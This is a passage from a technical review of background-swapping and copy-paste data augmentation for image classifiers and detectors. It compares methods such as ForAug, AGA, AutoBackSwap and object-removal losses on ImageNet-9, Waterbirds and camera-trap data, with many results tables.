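AGA, the method in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (2024), keeps the real object and generates only the background. A language model writes descriptions of scenes, such as a sunny day with a clear sky, and Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures. AGA then applies geometric changes such as shifts and rotations to the cut-out object and pastes it onto the generated scene.

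Nauen and colleagues compared AGA with their own method, ForAug, on ImageNet10, a set of about 13,000 images in ten classes. The baseline was CutMix, a common technique that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels. AGA added two generated images for each original. Preprocessing time is in hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-Ti | ViT-S | GPU-hours |
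|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 88.5 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 78.9 | – |
| AGA | 88.8 | 89.8 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 99.8 |
| ForAug | 89.9 | 91.7 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 2.5 |

ForAug was more accurate than AGA with all four networks, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, and its preprocessing took 40 times less compute. The accuracy comparison needs some caution because it comes from the ForAug paper. AGA's released code doesn't include the training procedure, so the ForAug paper uses a recipe of its own choice for both methods, with the same number of training updates. The difference for ViT-S is also smaller than the variation between AGA's training runs.

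The difference in computing time is more convincing because it follows from how the methods work. AGA generates a new picture for every composite, while ForAug fills each photograph once and can then combine it with any number of objects. At the same rate, AGA would need nearly 10,000 GPU-hours for all of ImageNet.

Nauen and colleagues also object that text prompts change which backgrounds appear in the training data. If the generator tends to produce sunny meadows, the classifier will be trained on too many of them. Recombining repaired photographs keeps the original mix of scenes. Generated scenes could still be useful when the original photographs contain very little variety. The ImageNet10 test measured only ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show which method reduces background reliance more.

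### Which background goes with which object

ForAug can take the background from the object's own photograph, another photograph of the same class, or a photograph of any class. Only the last choice makes the background independent of the label. With a same-class background, for example, a cow is likely to end up in another pasture.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. ForAug also included unedited photographs in the training data in all these experiments.

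| Background | TinyImageNet, ViT-Ti | TinyImageNet, ViT-S | ImageNet, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No composites | 66.1 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| Own | 67.2 | 69.9 | – |
| Same class | 70.0 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| Any class | 70.1 | 77.5 | 81.4 |

Nauen and colleagues conclude that diverse backgrounds matter more than plausible ones. For ViT-S on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose 5.6 points when each object could be placed on any background from its class instead of only its own, and another 2.0 points when backgrounds could come from any class. For ViT-Ti, the second step made almost no difference. Only the second step breaks the link between background and label, so most of the gain in ordinary accuracy comes from the extra variety.

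These results contradict the early experiment by Dundar and Garcia-Dorado, in which same-class backgrounds worked better than backgrounds from all classes. Their small network probably relied on the scene because it couldn't learn enough about the objects from only 500 training images. ForAug's larger datasets give a network more chance to learn the objects. The unedited photographs in its training data also preserve some of the usual link between object and scene, which helps on ordinary test images.

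Roder and Schweighofer think it is best to draw water and land backgrounds with equal probability, but this requires a label for every background. Instead, they usually pick a class at random and draw the background from its images, which has a similar effect because most waterbirds are on water.

On Waterbirds, balancing by background gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 93.0% for balancing by class and 93.1% for drawing from the whole pool. When the training data had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the figures were 92.2%, 92.2% and 91.7%. The first two are equal because class and background match perfectly in that data, which makes the two balanced draws the same procedure. All the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so it's hardly worth labelling backgrounds just to balance them.

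Waterbirds is a mild test of this choice because about a quarter of its training backgrounds show water. If only one background in a thousand did, drawing from the whole pool would produce very few composites with water, and balancing should matter more.

### Does the scene have to be plausible?

Pasting at random can put a horse in a kitchen or a boat in a tree. Research on object detection, where the task is to draw a box around every object, suggests this can do harm. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (2018), Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid trained a separate detector for each of 20 categories on 1,464 images from PASCAL VOC. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of pasting, at random positions and at positions a network predicted to be suitable.

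A network learned to predict an object's category from its surroundings, with the object hidden. To place a new object, it scored 200 random boxes in a picture and kept those where some category scored above 0.8. An object of that category could go into the box if, after moderate resizing, it filled at least 80% of the box.

The scores below are average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms. Some of the figures for ordinary training are calculated from the published improvements.

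| Category | No pasting | Random positions | Suitable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 48.8 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| Boat | 47.8 | 41.9 | 53.3 |
| Dining table | 61.0 | 45.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 62.0 |

Random pasting loses only about one point on average, and most of that loss comes from dining tables. The other 19 categories lose about 0.4 points on average. Birds, which appear in many different settings, benefited even from random positions. Suitable positions outperform random ones in every category, by a much larger margin than the loss from random pasting.

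Dvornik and colleagues also checked whether the damage came from the pasted edges or the wrong surroundings. For five categories, they enlarged each object slightly and pasted it back in the same place, which creates artifacts but keeps the context. The average score was 51.6, slightly above the 50.7 for ordinary training. The score fell to 33.9 when they used only objects pasted into random scenes. This is good evidence that their detectors relied on context.

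An extended version of the work, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, also covers semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. It reports that randomly pasting objects onto images hurts performance unless they land in the right context.

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, which studies the task of outlining each object separately. They took random objects from one COCO image and pasted them into another without considering the scene, so a giraffe could end up next to a football player of the same height. Across seven models, this raised average precision by a mean of 1.3 points for boxes and 0.8 for outlines.

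The amount of data is one possible explanation, since COCO has 118,000 training images. Dvornik and colleagues gained only 1.3 points from placing objects in suitable positions when they trained one detector on all 20 categories together, which gave it about 20 times as many labelled objects. But Ghiasi and colleagues found that random pasting helped most, adding 4.8 points, when they used only a tenth of COCO. That is still eight times as many images as Dvornik and colleagues had, so both results could be right if random pasting is harmful only with very little data.

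Dvornik and colleagues trained each single-category detector on composites made from pictures without that category, so boats always went into scenes that had no boats, and many of those scenes presumably had no water. Ghiasi and colleagues randomly chose both the picture an object came from and the one it was pasted into, so some objects ended up in familiar surroundings by chance.

The two studies also used different baselines. Dvornik and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained each detector for 6,000 steps. Ghiasi and colleagues mostly trained from scratch until performance stopped improving, which took up to 576 passes through the data, and they found that pasting helped more with longer training. They mainly compared random pasting with no pasting, which shows that random positions can help but leaves open whether suitable positions would help more.

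A detection or segmentation dataset has a label for every object, so Ghiasi and colleagues could leave the existing objects in the picture and correct the outlines of any that the pasted object covered. Image classification usually has only one label per picture, so ForAug has to remove the object already in the background picture first. A classifier also doesn't need to find the object's exact position, so its accuracy may suffer less when objects appear in strange places.

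"Plausible" also means different things in these experiments. For Dvornik and colleagues, it means that the immediate surroundings suit the object, and for Nauen and colleagues, that the background photograph comes from the right class. ForAug pastes objects at random positions even on same-class backgrounds, so its "plausible" composites can still show a cow floating above a pasture. Its results therefore don't contradict the finding that good positions help detectors.

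All these experiments used ordinary test photographs, where tables stand on floors and boats float on water, so a model that uses the scene has an advantage. Choosing plausible scenes makes it harder to stop a classifier from relying on the scene, because a scene is plausible for an object largely when the two often appear together. On Waterbirds, where half the test images show an unusual combination of bird and background, Roder and Schweighofer used random pairing and got high worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy no lower than that of ordinary training.

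Random backgrounds are therefore the better default for background swaps in classification. An unusual background can still be physically plausible, such as a beach with a cow standing on it. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their composites ignore scene geometry and suggest that a generative model could merge the object and background more naturally.

### Size and position

The size of the pasted object can also become a shortcut. If whales always fill the picture and insects never do, a network can use size to tell them apart. But an object that is too small may be impossible to recognise.

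ForAug bases the pasted object's size on the share of its original photograph that it filled and the share of the donor image that the removed object filled. One version of the rule averages these shares, and the other uses the whole range between them. Both allow a further 30% in either direction and keep the object's proportions.

Suppose a duck filled 10% of its photograph and the dog removed from the donor image filled 40%. The averaging rule gives 25%, so the duck would cover between 17.5% and 32.5% of the composite. The range rule allows anything from 7% to 52%. On TinyImageNet, the range rule raised accuracy from 64.6% to 65.5% for ViT-Ti and from 70.0% to 71.2% for ViT-S. In the ImageNet experiment with unfilled backgrounds, varying the size in this way added 11.4 points.

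Ghiasi and colleagues vary size even more, resizing both pictures to between 0.1 and 2 times their original size before pasting. They don't rotate the objects. AutoBackSwap resizes, shifts and rotates the cut-out, and Roder and Schweighofer say these changes improve its results further.

ForAug is equally likely to place the object at any location. Nauen and colleagues compared this with rules that favour the centre or the edges. They favoured the centre by averaging two or three random positions, since averages tend to fall near the middle. They favoured the edges by taking the same averages and then swapping the central and outer parts of the range.

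The table gives the accuracy of ViT-S on TinyImageNet. The last two columns are for composites with objects mostly near the edges or mostly near the centre.

| Position in training | Ordinary images | Objects near edges | Objects near centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| No composites | 68.9 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Strongly towards edges | 71.3 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Uniform | 72.3 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Strongly towards centre | 71.4 | 77.2 | 79.7 |

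Placing objects uniformly across the image gave the best accuracy on ordinary images and on objects near the centre. For objects near the edges, a milder preference for the edges in training did slightly better, at 80.0%. Favouring the centre didn't improve accuracy on ordinary images, even though it makes the training images more like them, and it lowered accuracy on objects near the edges.

Nauen and colleagues also measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on objects being in the middle. They divided the image into nine cells, pasted a small object into each in turn and calculated how far the average accuracy in the eight outer cells fell below the accuracy in the centre. With ForAug, this relative loss fell from 24.0% to 16.4% for ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 15.6% for a large vision transformer. But it rose slightly, from 18.9% to 19.5%, for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with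 a stronger training recipe.

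## Training on composites and on images with the object removed

Composites can replace the original photographs in the training data or be added to them. This choice determines how much of the usual link between object and background remains.

### Replacing, adding and mixing

The AutoBackSwap method of Roder and Schweighofer trains the classifier only on composites. Each training step draws some cut-out objects, pastes each onto a random background and updates the classifier with the ordinary loss. This works well on Waterbirds, but that dataset is unusual because its images were themselves made by pasting birds onto scenes. A network trained only on composites is therefore tested on the same kind of image.

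In *Bg-Mix*, Srivastava, Grah and colleagues (2026) train detectors to find virus particles in electron microscope pictures. They swap the background of each training image with probability p, which changes only some of the images and keeps the number per epoch the same. Values of p between 0.25 and 0.75 improved the detector on one dataset, but any value above 0.01 made it worse on the other.

With p at 0.5, average precision on the first dataset rose by 2.6 points for one detector and 3.3 for another. With p at 0.01, average precision on the second dataset rose by 0.8 points for both detectors. This smaller gain is weak evidence, because the second dataset has only about 420 training images, so a p of 0.01 changes about four per epoch. An older copy-and-paste method, applied just as rarely, lowered one detector's score by 1.8 points and raised the other's by 2.6. Such large differences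 from so few edits suggest that the scores vary a lot by chance.

Another option is to keep all the originals and add composites. AGA adds two composites per photograph, which triples the number of updates per epoch, so Nauen and colleagues trained models with it for 100 epochs instead of 300 when they compared it with ForAug. An extra loss term can also use composites, as in Decompose-and-Compose, which retrains only the last layer.

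In every epoch, ForAug shows the classifier each object once, either in its original photograph (with probability p) or in a new composite. It makes the composites during training, which lengthened each update of a medium-sized vision transformer by only about 1%.

The probability p can stay constant or change over time. Nauen and colleagues compared several schedules on TinyImageNet, using backgrounds from the object's own class.

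| Share of original photographs | ViT-Ti | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary training) | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| None | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| Constant 20% | 69.8 | 75.0 |
| Constant 33% | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| Constant 50% | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Rising in a straight line | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Falling in a straight line | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Rising along a cosine curve | 71.3 | 75.7 |

Reducing the share of original photographs during training was hardly better than using none, although a falling share should include about as many of them as one that rises linearly. So it matters when the network trains on the originals, and finishing with them seems to help. The cosine schedule did best, but its lead over the best constant share is no larger than the variation between training runs.

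### ForAug's ablation on ImageNet

Nauen and colleagues also built up their method one step at a time on ImageNet, training a ViT-S at each step. Ordinary training on the photographs alone gives 79.1% accuracy.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain copy and paste | 31.3 |
| With varied object sizes | 43.0 |
| With the donor image's object removed and the hole filled | 68.7 |
| With original photographs mixed in | 81.2 |
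| Full method | 81.4 |

Training only on composites was 10.4 points worse than ordinary training, even with infilled backgrounds. ForAug did better than ordinary training only when Nauen and colleagues mixed in the original images, which added 12.5 points.

That gain has two plausible explanations. First, composites look different from photographs. The cut-outs have the wrong lighting, may lack a leg or an ear, and can float above the ground, so a network trained only on composites is poorly prepared for ordinary test images. Second, random backgrounds remove context that helps classify those test images, such as the water around a ship.

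If the problem is how the composites look, better masks and blending could make the original images unnecessary. If the network is missing context, the originals help by restoring some of the correlation between object and background that the swap removed, and they would still help if the composites were more realistic.

The TinyImageNet results suggest that appearance plays a part. Those composites used same-class backgrounds, which preserve most of the link between class and scene, yet the cosine schedule still added 4.1 points for ViT-Ti and 2.8 for ViT-S. These gains are much smaller than the 12.5 points on ImageNet, so lost context may also matter there, but the datasets differ too much to estimate its effect by subtraction. Same-class backgrounds also lose some context, since a ship pasted at a random position may end up in the sky.

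The ImageNet-9 results from Sauer and Geiger suggest that the look of composites is not the main obstacle. If it were, their network trained only on Mixed-Rand composites should have done worse on original photographs than on new Mixed-Rand images, but it did slightly better.

Some context is also worth keeping because it remains valid in new places. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) adapts copy and paste to wildlife cameras, which take many pictures with no animal in them. It pastes each animal only onto empty pictures from cameras that have recorded the same species, so the habitat still fits. A classifier trained this way scored 50.2 on cameras from the training data and 36.5 on new ones. Pasting within the same country gave 49.3 and 36.7. The similar scores suggest that both rules preserve the same geographic information, but they don't show how much that information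 helps.

Training on composites alone does badly, but ForAug's full mixture beat ordinary training in all seven networks that Nauen and colleagues tested on ImageNet. The gains ranged from 0.5 percentage points for ResNet-50 to 4.5 for a large vision transformer. The greater variety of training images probably explains much of the improvement. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 79.1% for the small vision transformer to 75.3% for the large one, which Nauen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With ForAug, it fell only from 81.4% to 79.8%. ForAug's own robustness test suggests that the networks also rely less on the background.

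### A loss for each kind of edited image

Chang and colleagues keep the original photographs and add two edited versions of each, one with a changed background and one with the object removed. The network trains on the sum of three losses:

L = −ln p_y(x) − ln p_y(x_bg) − ln(1 − p_y(x_rem)),

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the original class y, x is the photograph, x_bg is the image with a changed background and x_rem is the image with the object removed. The first two terms are the ordinary classification loss. They fall as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, whatever is behind the object.

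The third term falls as the network becomes less confident in the old class. If the network gives an image of an empty lake a 90% chance of being a waterbird, the term is 2.30. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 0.11. The term doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

Chang and colleagues tried two other targets for object-removed images. One was a uniform prediction, meaning the same probability for every class. It "worked poorly" at removing spurious correlations, and they don't explain why. The target seems natural, since a picture without an object belongs to none of the classes.

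The table uses the Waterbirds counts, pooling the original photographs with an equal number of images with the object removed. It shows the share of label weight that goes to "waterbird" on each background. An image with a uniform target counts as half a waterbird and half a landbird.

| Target for object-removed images | Waterbird share on water | Waterbird share on land |
|---|---|---|
| No such images | 85.2% | 1.6% |
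| Uniform prediction | 67.6% | 25.8% |
| Not the old class | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The uniform target only halves the difference between water and land, so the background still helps to predict the label. The target "not the old class" removes the difference because, with only two classes, the object-removed images contain the original correlation in reverse and cancel it out.

The uniform target may have a second problem. A network can learn to give every class equal probability when an image contains no object, and still use the background when it contains one. This would give a low loss on the empty scenes without changing how the network classifies real photographs. The chosen target allows a similar solution, but the network would have to learn to predict a landbird for an empty lake and a waterbird for the same lake with a bird in it.

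The other alternative spread the probability evenly over all classes except the old one. With two classes, this is identical to the chosen loss. With nine, it also requires things that have little to do with the shortcut, such as giving an empty lake the same probability of being a fish as a musical instrument. This alternative worked less well than the chosen loss.

### What Chang and colleagues put in the gaps

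To fill the region left by a removed object, Chang and colleagues compared flat grey, random noise, shuffled pixels, tiling and a pretrained inpainting network. Shuffling rearranges the region's original pixels, which destroys shapes and textures but keeps colours.

They also used noise and shuffling to make new backgrounds. A third kind of background came from an adversarial attack, which changes the existing background pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. The fourth was an ordinary background swap, using a tiled background from a photograph of another class.

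The ImageNet-9 experiments omit the background swap because the test images are made in much the same way, which would have given it an unfair advantage. The Waterbirds results omit it too. Most of the evidence from this work is therefore about hiding the old background, and only the camera-trap experiment tests putting the object in another real scene.

Apart from ordinary training, the main baseline was a saliency penalty. It measures how sensitive the correct class's score is to small changes in each background pixel, then adds the average squared sensitivity to the loss. This discourages reliance on the background without editing any images. All results below are averages of three training runs with a variant of ResNet-50.

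### ImageNet-9

Chang and colleagues trained on about 45,000 ImageNet-9 photographs, without pretraining.

| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Saliency penalty | 82.5 | 71.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Object removed, tiling | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Object removed, inpainting | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Shuffled background | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 |
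| Inpainting and shuffled background | 81.2 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Both, with saliency penalty | 81.9 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 55.5 |

The best combination raised accuracy on next-class backgrounds from 47.5% to 55.5%, with almost no loss on the original photographs. Nearly all the gain came from the edited images. The saliency penalty added 1.3 points at the end, less than the variation between runs.

Training on images with shuffled backgrounds improved accuracy on all four test sets, including the one where the old backgrounds are useful. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the network having more images from which to learn the objects. Training on images with the object removed lowered accuracy when the background matched the class and raised it when it didn't, as one would expect if the network relied less on the background.

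Because Mixed-Next images keep the original objects, any increase in the next class's probability comes from the edit. The increase was 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with inpainted object-removed images and 6.8 with the full combination. Shuffling, which gave the larger gain in accuracy, therefore reduced background reliance only slightly.

Tiling failed badly, lowering accuracy on Mixed-Same by 12.2 points while hardly changing accuracy on original photographs. The background gap fell from 19.5 to 12.3 points, but this was not an improvement, because it resulted from the drop in Mixed-Same accuracy.

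The way the test images were made may explain the failure. During training, the network saw tiled backgrounds only in pictures where the correct answer was "not this class". The mixed test images also have tiled backgrounds, and in Mixed-Same the background comes from the correct class. A network that learned to treat tiling as evidence against the background's class would do worst on Mixed-Same, as this one did. Chang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

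### Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network and split the test set in half. One half has the usual backgrounds, and the other has flipped ones, with waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Accuracy on the flipped half averages over both kinds of bird, so it isn't the same as worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Usual backgrounds | Flipped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
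| Ordinary | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Saliency penalty | 98.4 | 77.6 |
| Object removed, shuffling | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| Object removed, noise | 98.1 | 73.2 |
| Object removed, tiling | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| Object removed, grey | 96.0 | 81.9 |
| Object removed, inpainting | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Noise background | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Inpainting and noise background | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| Both, with saliency penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 |

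The best combination gained 14.5 points on flipped backgrounds and lost 3.6 on the usual ones. Images with the object removed helped more than new backgrounds, whereas on ImageNet-9 new backgrounds helped more. This fits the calculation above, in which reversed labels exactly cancel the correlation only when there are two classes.

Shuffling the bird's pixels gave worse results than ordinary training, and replacing them with noise did almost as badly as shuffling. A shuffled gull is still white and grey, so the loss may teach the network that those colours are evidence against "waterbird". That wouldn't explain the result for noise, which contains none of the bird's colours. Both fills leave a speckled patch, which the network could learn to recognise instead of changing how it uses the background. But grey patches should be just as easy to recognise, and they helped on average, with a large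 spread of 4.9 points between runs.

Chang and colleagues conclude that removing the object works best when the fill looks natural, and recommend trying several fills on each new dataset. AutoBackSwap, which never trains on the empty scene by itself, is less sensitive to the choice of fill.

Roder and Schweighofer repeated the method with the newer inpainting network AOT-GAN and exact masks. This version reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training and 93.0% for AutoBackSwap. When they removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, it reached 79.1%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training and 92.2% for AutoBackSwap.

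This suggests that swapping in real scenes works better than the two extra losses, at least on Waterbirds. On the generated vehicle pictures, the methods performed about equally, with worst-group accuracies of 87.5% for the extra losses and 87.2% for AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer also argue that extra loss terms may be hard to balance. Chang and colleagues add theirs with equal weight, and the exact cancellation on Waterbirds requires the object-removed images to have the same weight as the originals.

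### Camera traps

The third dataset, Caltech Camera Traps, contains unedited photographs from 20 locations in the American Southwest, where motion or heat triggers a fixed camera. The task is to recognise 15 classes of animals. Chang and colleagues trained on 13,553 images and tested on 15,827 from the same locations and 23,275 from new ones. Because some animals are much more common than others, they measured AUC instead of accuracy. AUC shows how well the classifier ranks images of a class above other images. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across runs.

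| Training | Same locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 (1.9) | 70.2 (1.2) |
| Saliency penalty | 86.6 (1.2) | 72.2 (1.1) |
| Background swap | 82.7 (1.7) | 70.8 (0.9) |
| Shuffled background | 84.2 (2.4) | 70.8 (1.9) |
| Adversarial background | 84.9 (2.1) | 71.9 (1.8) |
| Object removed, tiling | 86.2 (1.6) | 70.4 (2.8) |
| Tiling and shuffled background | 85.0 (1.3) | 72.3 (2.1) |
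| Tiling and saliency penalty | 86.9 (0.9) | 74.0 (1.0) |
| All three | 87.0 (1.4) | 73.2 (1.1) |

The plain background swap raised AUC at new locations by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs. The best AUC, 74.0, came from training with tiled object-removed images, the saliency penalty, and no images of animals on new backgrounds. Adding shuffled backgrounds to that combination didn't help.

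These are the most realistic of the three tests, so it matters that swapping gave only a small gain. The gain may be small partly because swaps use only backgrounds from the training cameras, so they break the link between a location and its usual animals but don't show the network any new places. Cameras also differ in ways that swaps don't change, such as how far away the animals usually are.

The data may also be part of the problem. Chang and colleagues mention that there were few training images, that many animals appear small in the picture, and that lighting changes even at a single location. Object-removed images helped mainly at the familiar locations, which suggests that the network was also using misleading cues there.

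Tiling was the worst fill on ImageNet-9 but one of the better ones on the camera-trap images. The camera-trap test images contain no tiling, so this result is consistent with ImageNet-9's tiled test images having caused the failure there.

### Saliency on the object and accuracy

Chang and colleagues also checked whether networks that rely more on the object are more accurate when the background is misleading. They calculated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, then measured how well these values separated the object's pixels from the background. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the pixels that contribute most are mostly on the object.

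This score explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy on Mixed-Next across all their ImageNet-9 networks. It explained 16% on camera traps at new locations and only 8% on flipped Waterbirds. The link was even weaker on images with the usual backgrounds.

For individual networks, the saliency score can be a misleading guide to accuracy. On flipped Waterbirds, a very strong saliency penalty raised the score from 48.8 to 57.7, the highest value in the comparison, but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.4%. Training on images with the object removed by inpainting left the score almost unchanged at 48.4 and raised accuracy to 85.6%. On Mixed-Next, networks trained with a strong penalty and with shuffled backgrounds had nearly the same saliency score (61.2 and 61.6), but accuracies of 45.9% and 53.3%.

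A strong penalty can make the network less sensitive to small changes in the background without making it better at recognising the object. The penalty also acts only on small changes to pixels, while a different background changes the whole scene. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is therefore a better basis for choosing between training methods than saliency maps, which are useful only as a supplement.

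## Whether background reliance falls

Training on composites greatly reduces the mistakes networks make on objects with misleading backgrounds. Most of the evidence comes from test images that researchers pasted together or generated. Tests on ordinary photographs are rarer, and in those it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from relying less on the background.

### Training on Mixed-Rand composites

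Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet-9 photographs and another on the same number of Mixed-Rand composites, in which each object has a background from a random class.

| Test images | Trained on photographs | Trained on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Same-class background | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Random-class background | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Next-class background | 48.8 | 71.1 |
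| Object on black | 63.2 | 74.9 |
| Background alone, tiled | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| Background alone, black box | 32.9 | 15.3 |

Training on composites raised accuracy by about 18 points on random backgrounds (17.3 in the paper's text) and by 22.3 points on next-class backgrounds. With the object removed, the network trained on composites was right only about 15% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy varied by only 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the object. This is strong evidence that the network had mostly stopped using the background.

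Accuracy on the original photographs fell by 12.7 points. Lost context explains some of that drop, but probably not all of it. The bad cut-outs left in the training composites probably lowered accuracy on every test set.

A network can also do well on odd backgrounds without ignoring them. Xiao and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with the 14.3-point background gap on about four times as many ordinary photographs. It did at least as well on random and next-class backgrounds as the network trained on composites, because it had become better at recognising the objects.

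Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reduced background reliance with much less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), the paper that introduced DFR. They kept the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer. When they retrained it on the original ImageNet-9 photographs, the network correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% of Mixed-Rand images. Retraining the layer on Mixed-Rand composites instead improved both results, as well as accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings.

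An equal mix of composites and originals preserved most of the accuracy on original photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the small remaining loss to the fact that the backgrounds in those photographs contain useful information. Composites therefore don't necessarily cause the large loss seen in the earlier experiment.

### AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset normally includes a few counterexamples, which show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Roder and Schweighofer trained on the dataset with and without these images, and each time tested on all four combinations of bird type and background.

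The comparison also includes AFR and CORAL. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on the images that the first network handles badly. CORAL adds a penalty that makes the network's features vary in similar ways on different kinds of background. "Heavy augmentation" means mixing whole images, pasting rectangles between them and changing their colours.

| Method | Worst group, with counterexamples | Average | Worst group, without counterexamples | Average |
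|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 88.5 | 22.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 93.6 | 22.0 | 65.0 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

Removing the counterexamples hardly affected AutoBackSwap, because it makes its own. Every other method fell below 35% accuracy in the worst group, except the method of Chang and colleagues, which also edits the images.

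AutoBackSwap's lead is less certain when counterexamples are available. Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that most methods wouldn't benefit from background labels at that stage. This may have hurt some competing methods. Group DRO reached 82.2% in their test but 91.4% in the results listed by Kirichenko and colleagues, and DFR reached 92.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' own test. DFR and AutoBackSwap are probably about equally good when labelled counterexamples are available.

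Roder and Schweighofer repeated the experiment with a vision transformer. AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with counterexamples and 89.8% without. The method of Chang and colleagues reached 78.5% with counterexamples and 45.5% without. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune any method's settings for the new network, so the results are stronger evidence that AutoBackSwap still works than of how the methods compare.

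Standard augmentation cannot replace a background swap. Heavy augmentation halved worst-group accuracy when there were no counterexamples. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that heavy augmentation increases the network's reliance on backgrounds, but they didn't test this.

### Why reweighting fails without counterexamples

Reweighting methods minimise a loss of the form

Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of image i and cannot be negative. Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A classifier that looks only at the background then gets every training image right, and so does one that looks only at the bird. Both can bring every term close to zero, so no choice of weights favours the bird.

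Group DRO has the same problem, because only two groups are left in the training data and the background alone is enough to tell them apart. AFR gives more weight to images with a high loss, but the training data has no images where relying on the background would give the wrong class.

CORAL may even do harm, because it makes the features of water images and land images more alike. Without counterexamples, every water image shows a waterbird and every land image shows a landbird, so the penalty could remove differences the classifier needs to tell the birds apart.

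Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network often learns good enough features even when its training data contain no counterexamples, which are images that break the usual link between object and background. Such images are still needed to retrain the last layer to give more weight to object features than to background features. Composites can fill this role, as in the experiment with Mixed-Rand images and in Decompose-and-Compose, so background swaps and last-layer retraining work well together.

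If real counterexamples exist, DFR is usually the easier choice. It needs group labels for a small balanced set but no masks, and retraining takes minutes even on a large dataset. It also works on shortcuts that swapping backgrounds can't remove, such as gender in CelebA.

### Generated dogs and vehicles

Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six environments. In its one-to-one tasks, 90% of each breed's training pictures show a background specific to that breed, and the other 10% show a background that all breeds share. The test pictures show each breed on backgrounds it never appeared on in training.

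In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds during training, and the other two share another pair. The background therefore narrows the answer to two breeds. The test swaps the pairs, so the background then indicates the wrong two breeds.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last three columns are for general-purpose models with no training on Spawrious.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP | Qwen3-VL | SAM 3 |
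|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 59.9 |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 85.7 | 59.7 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 51.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 64.0 |

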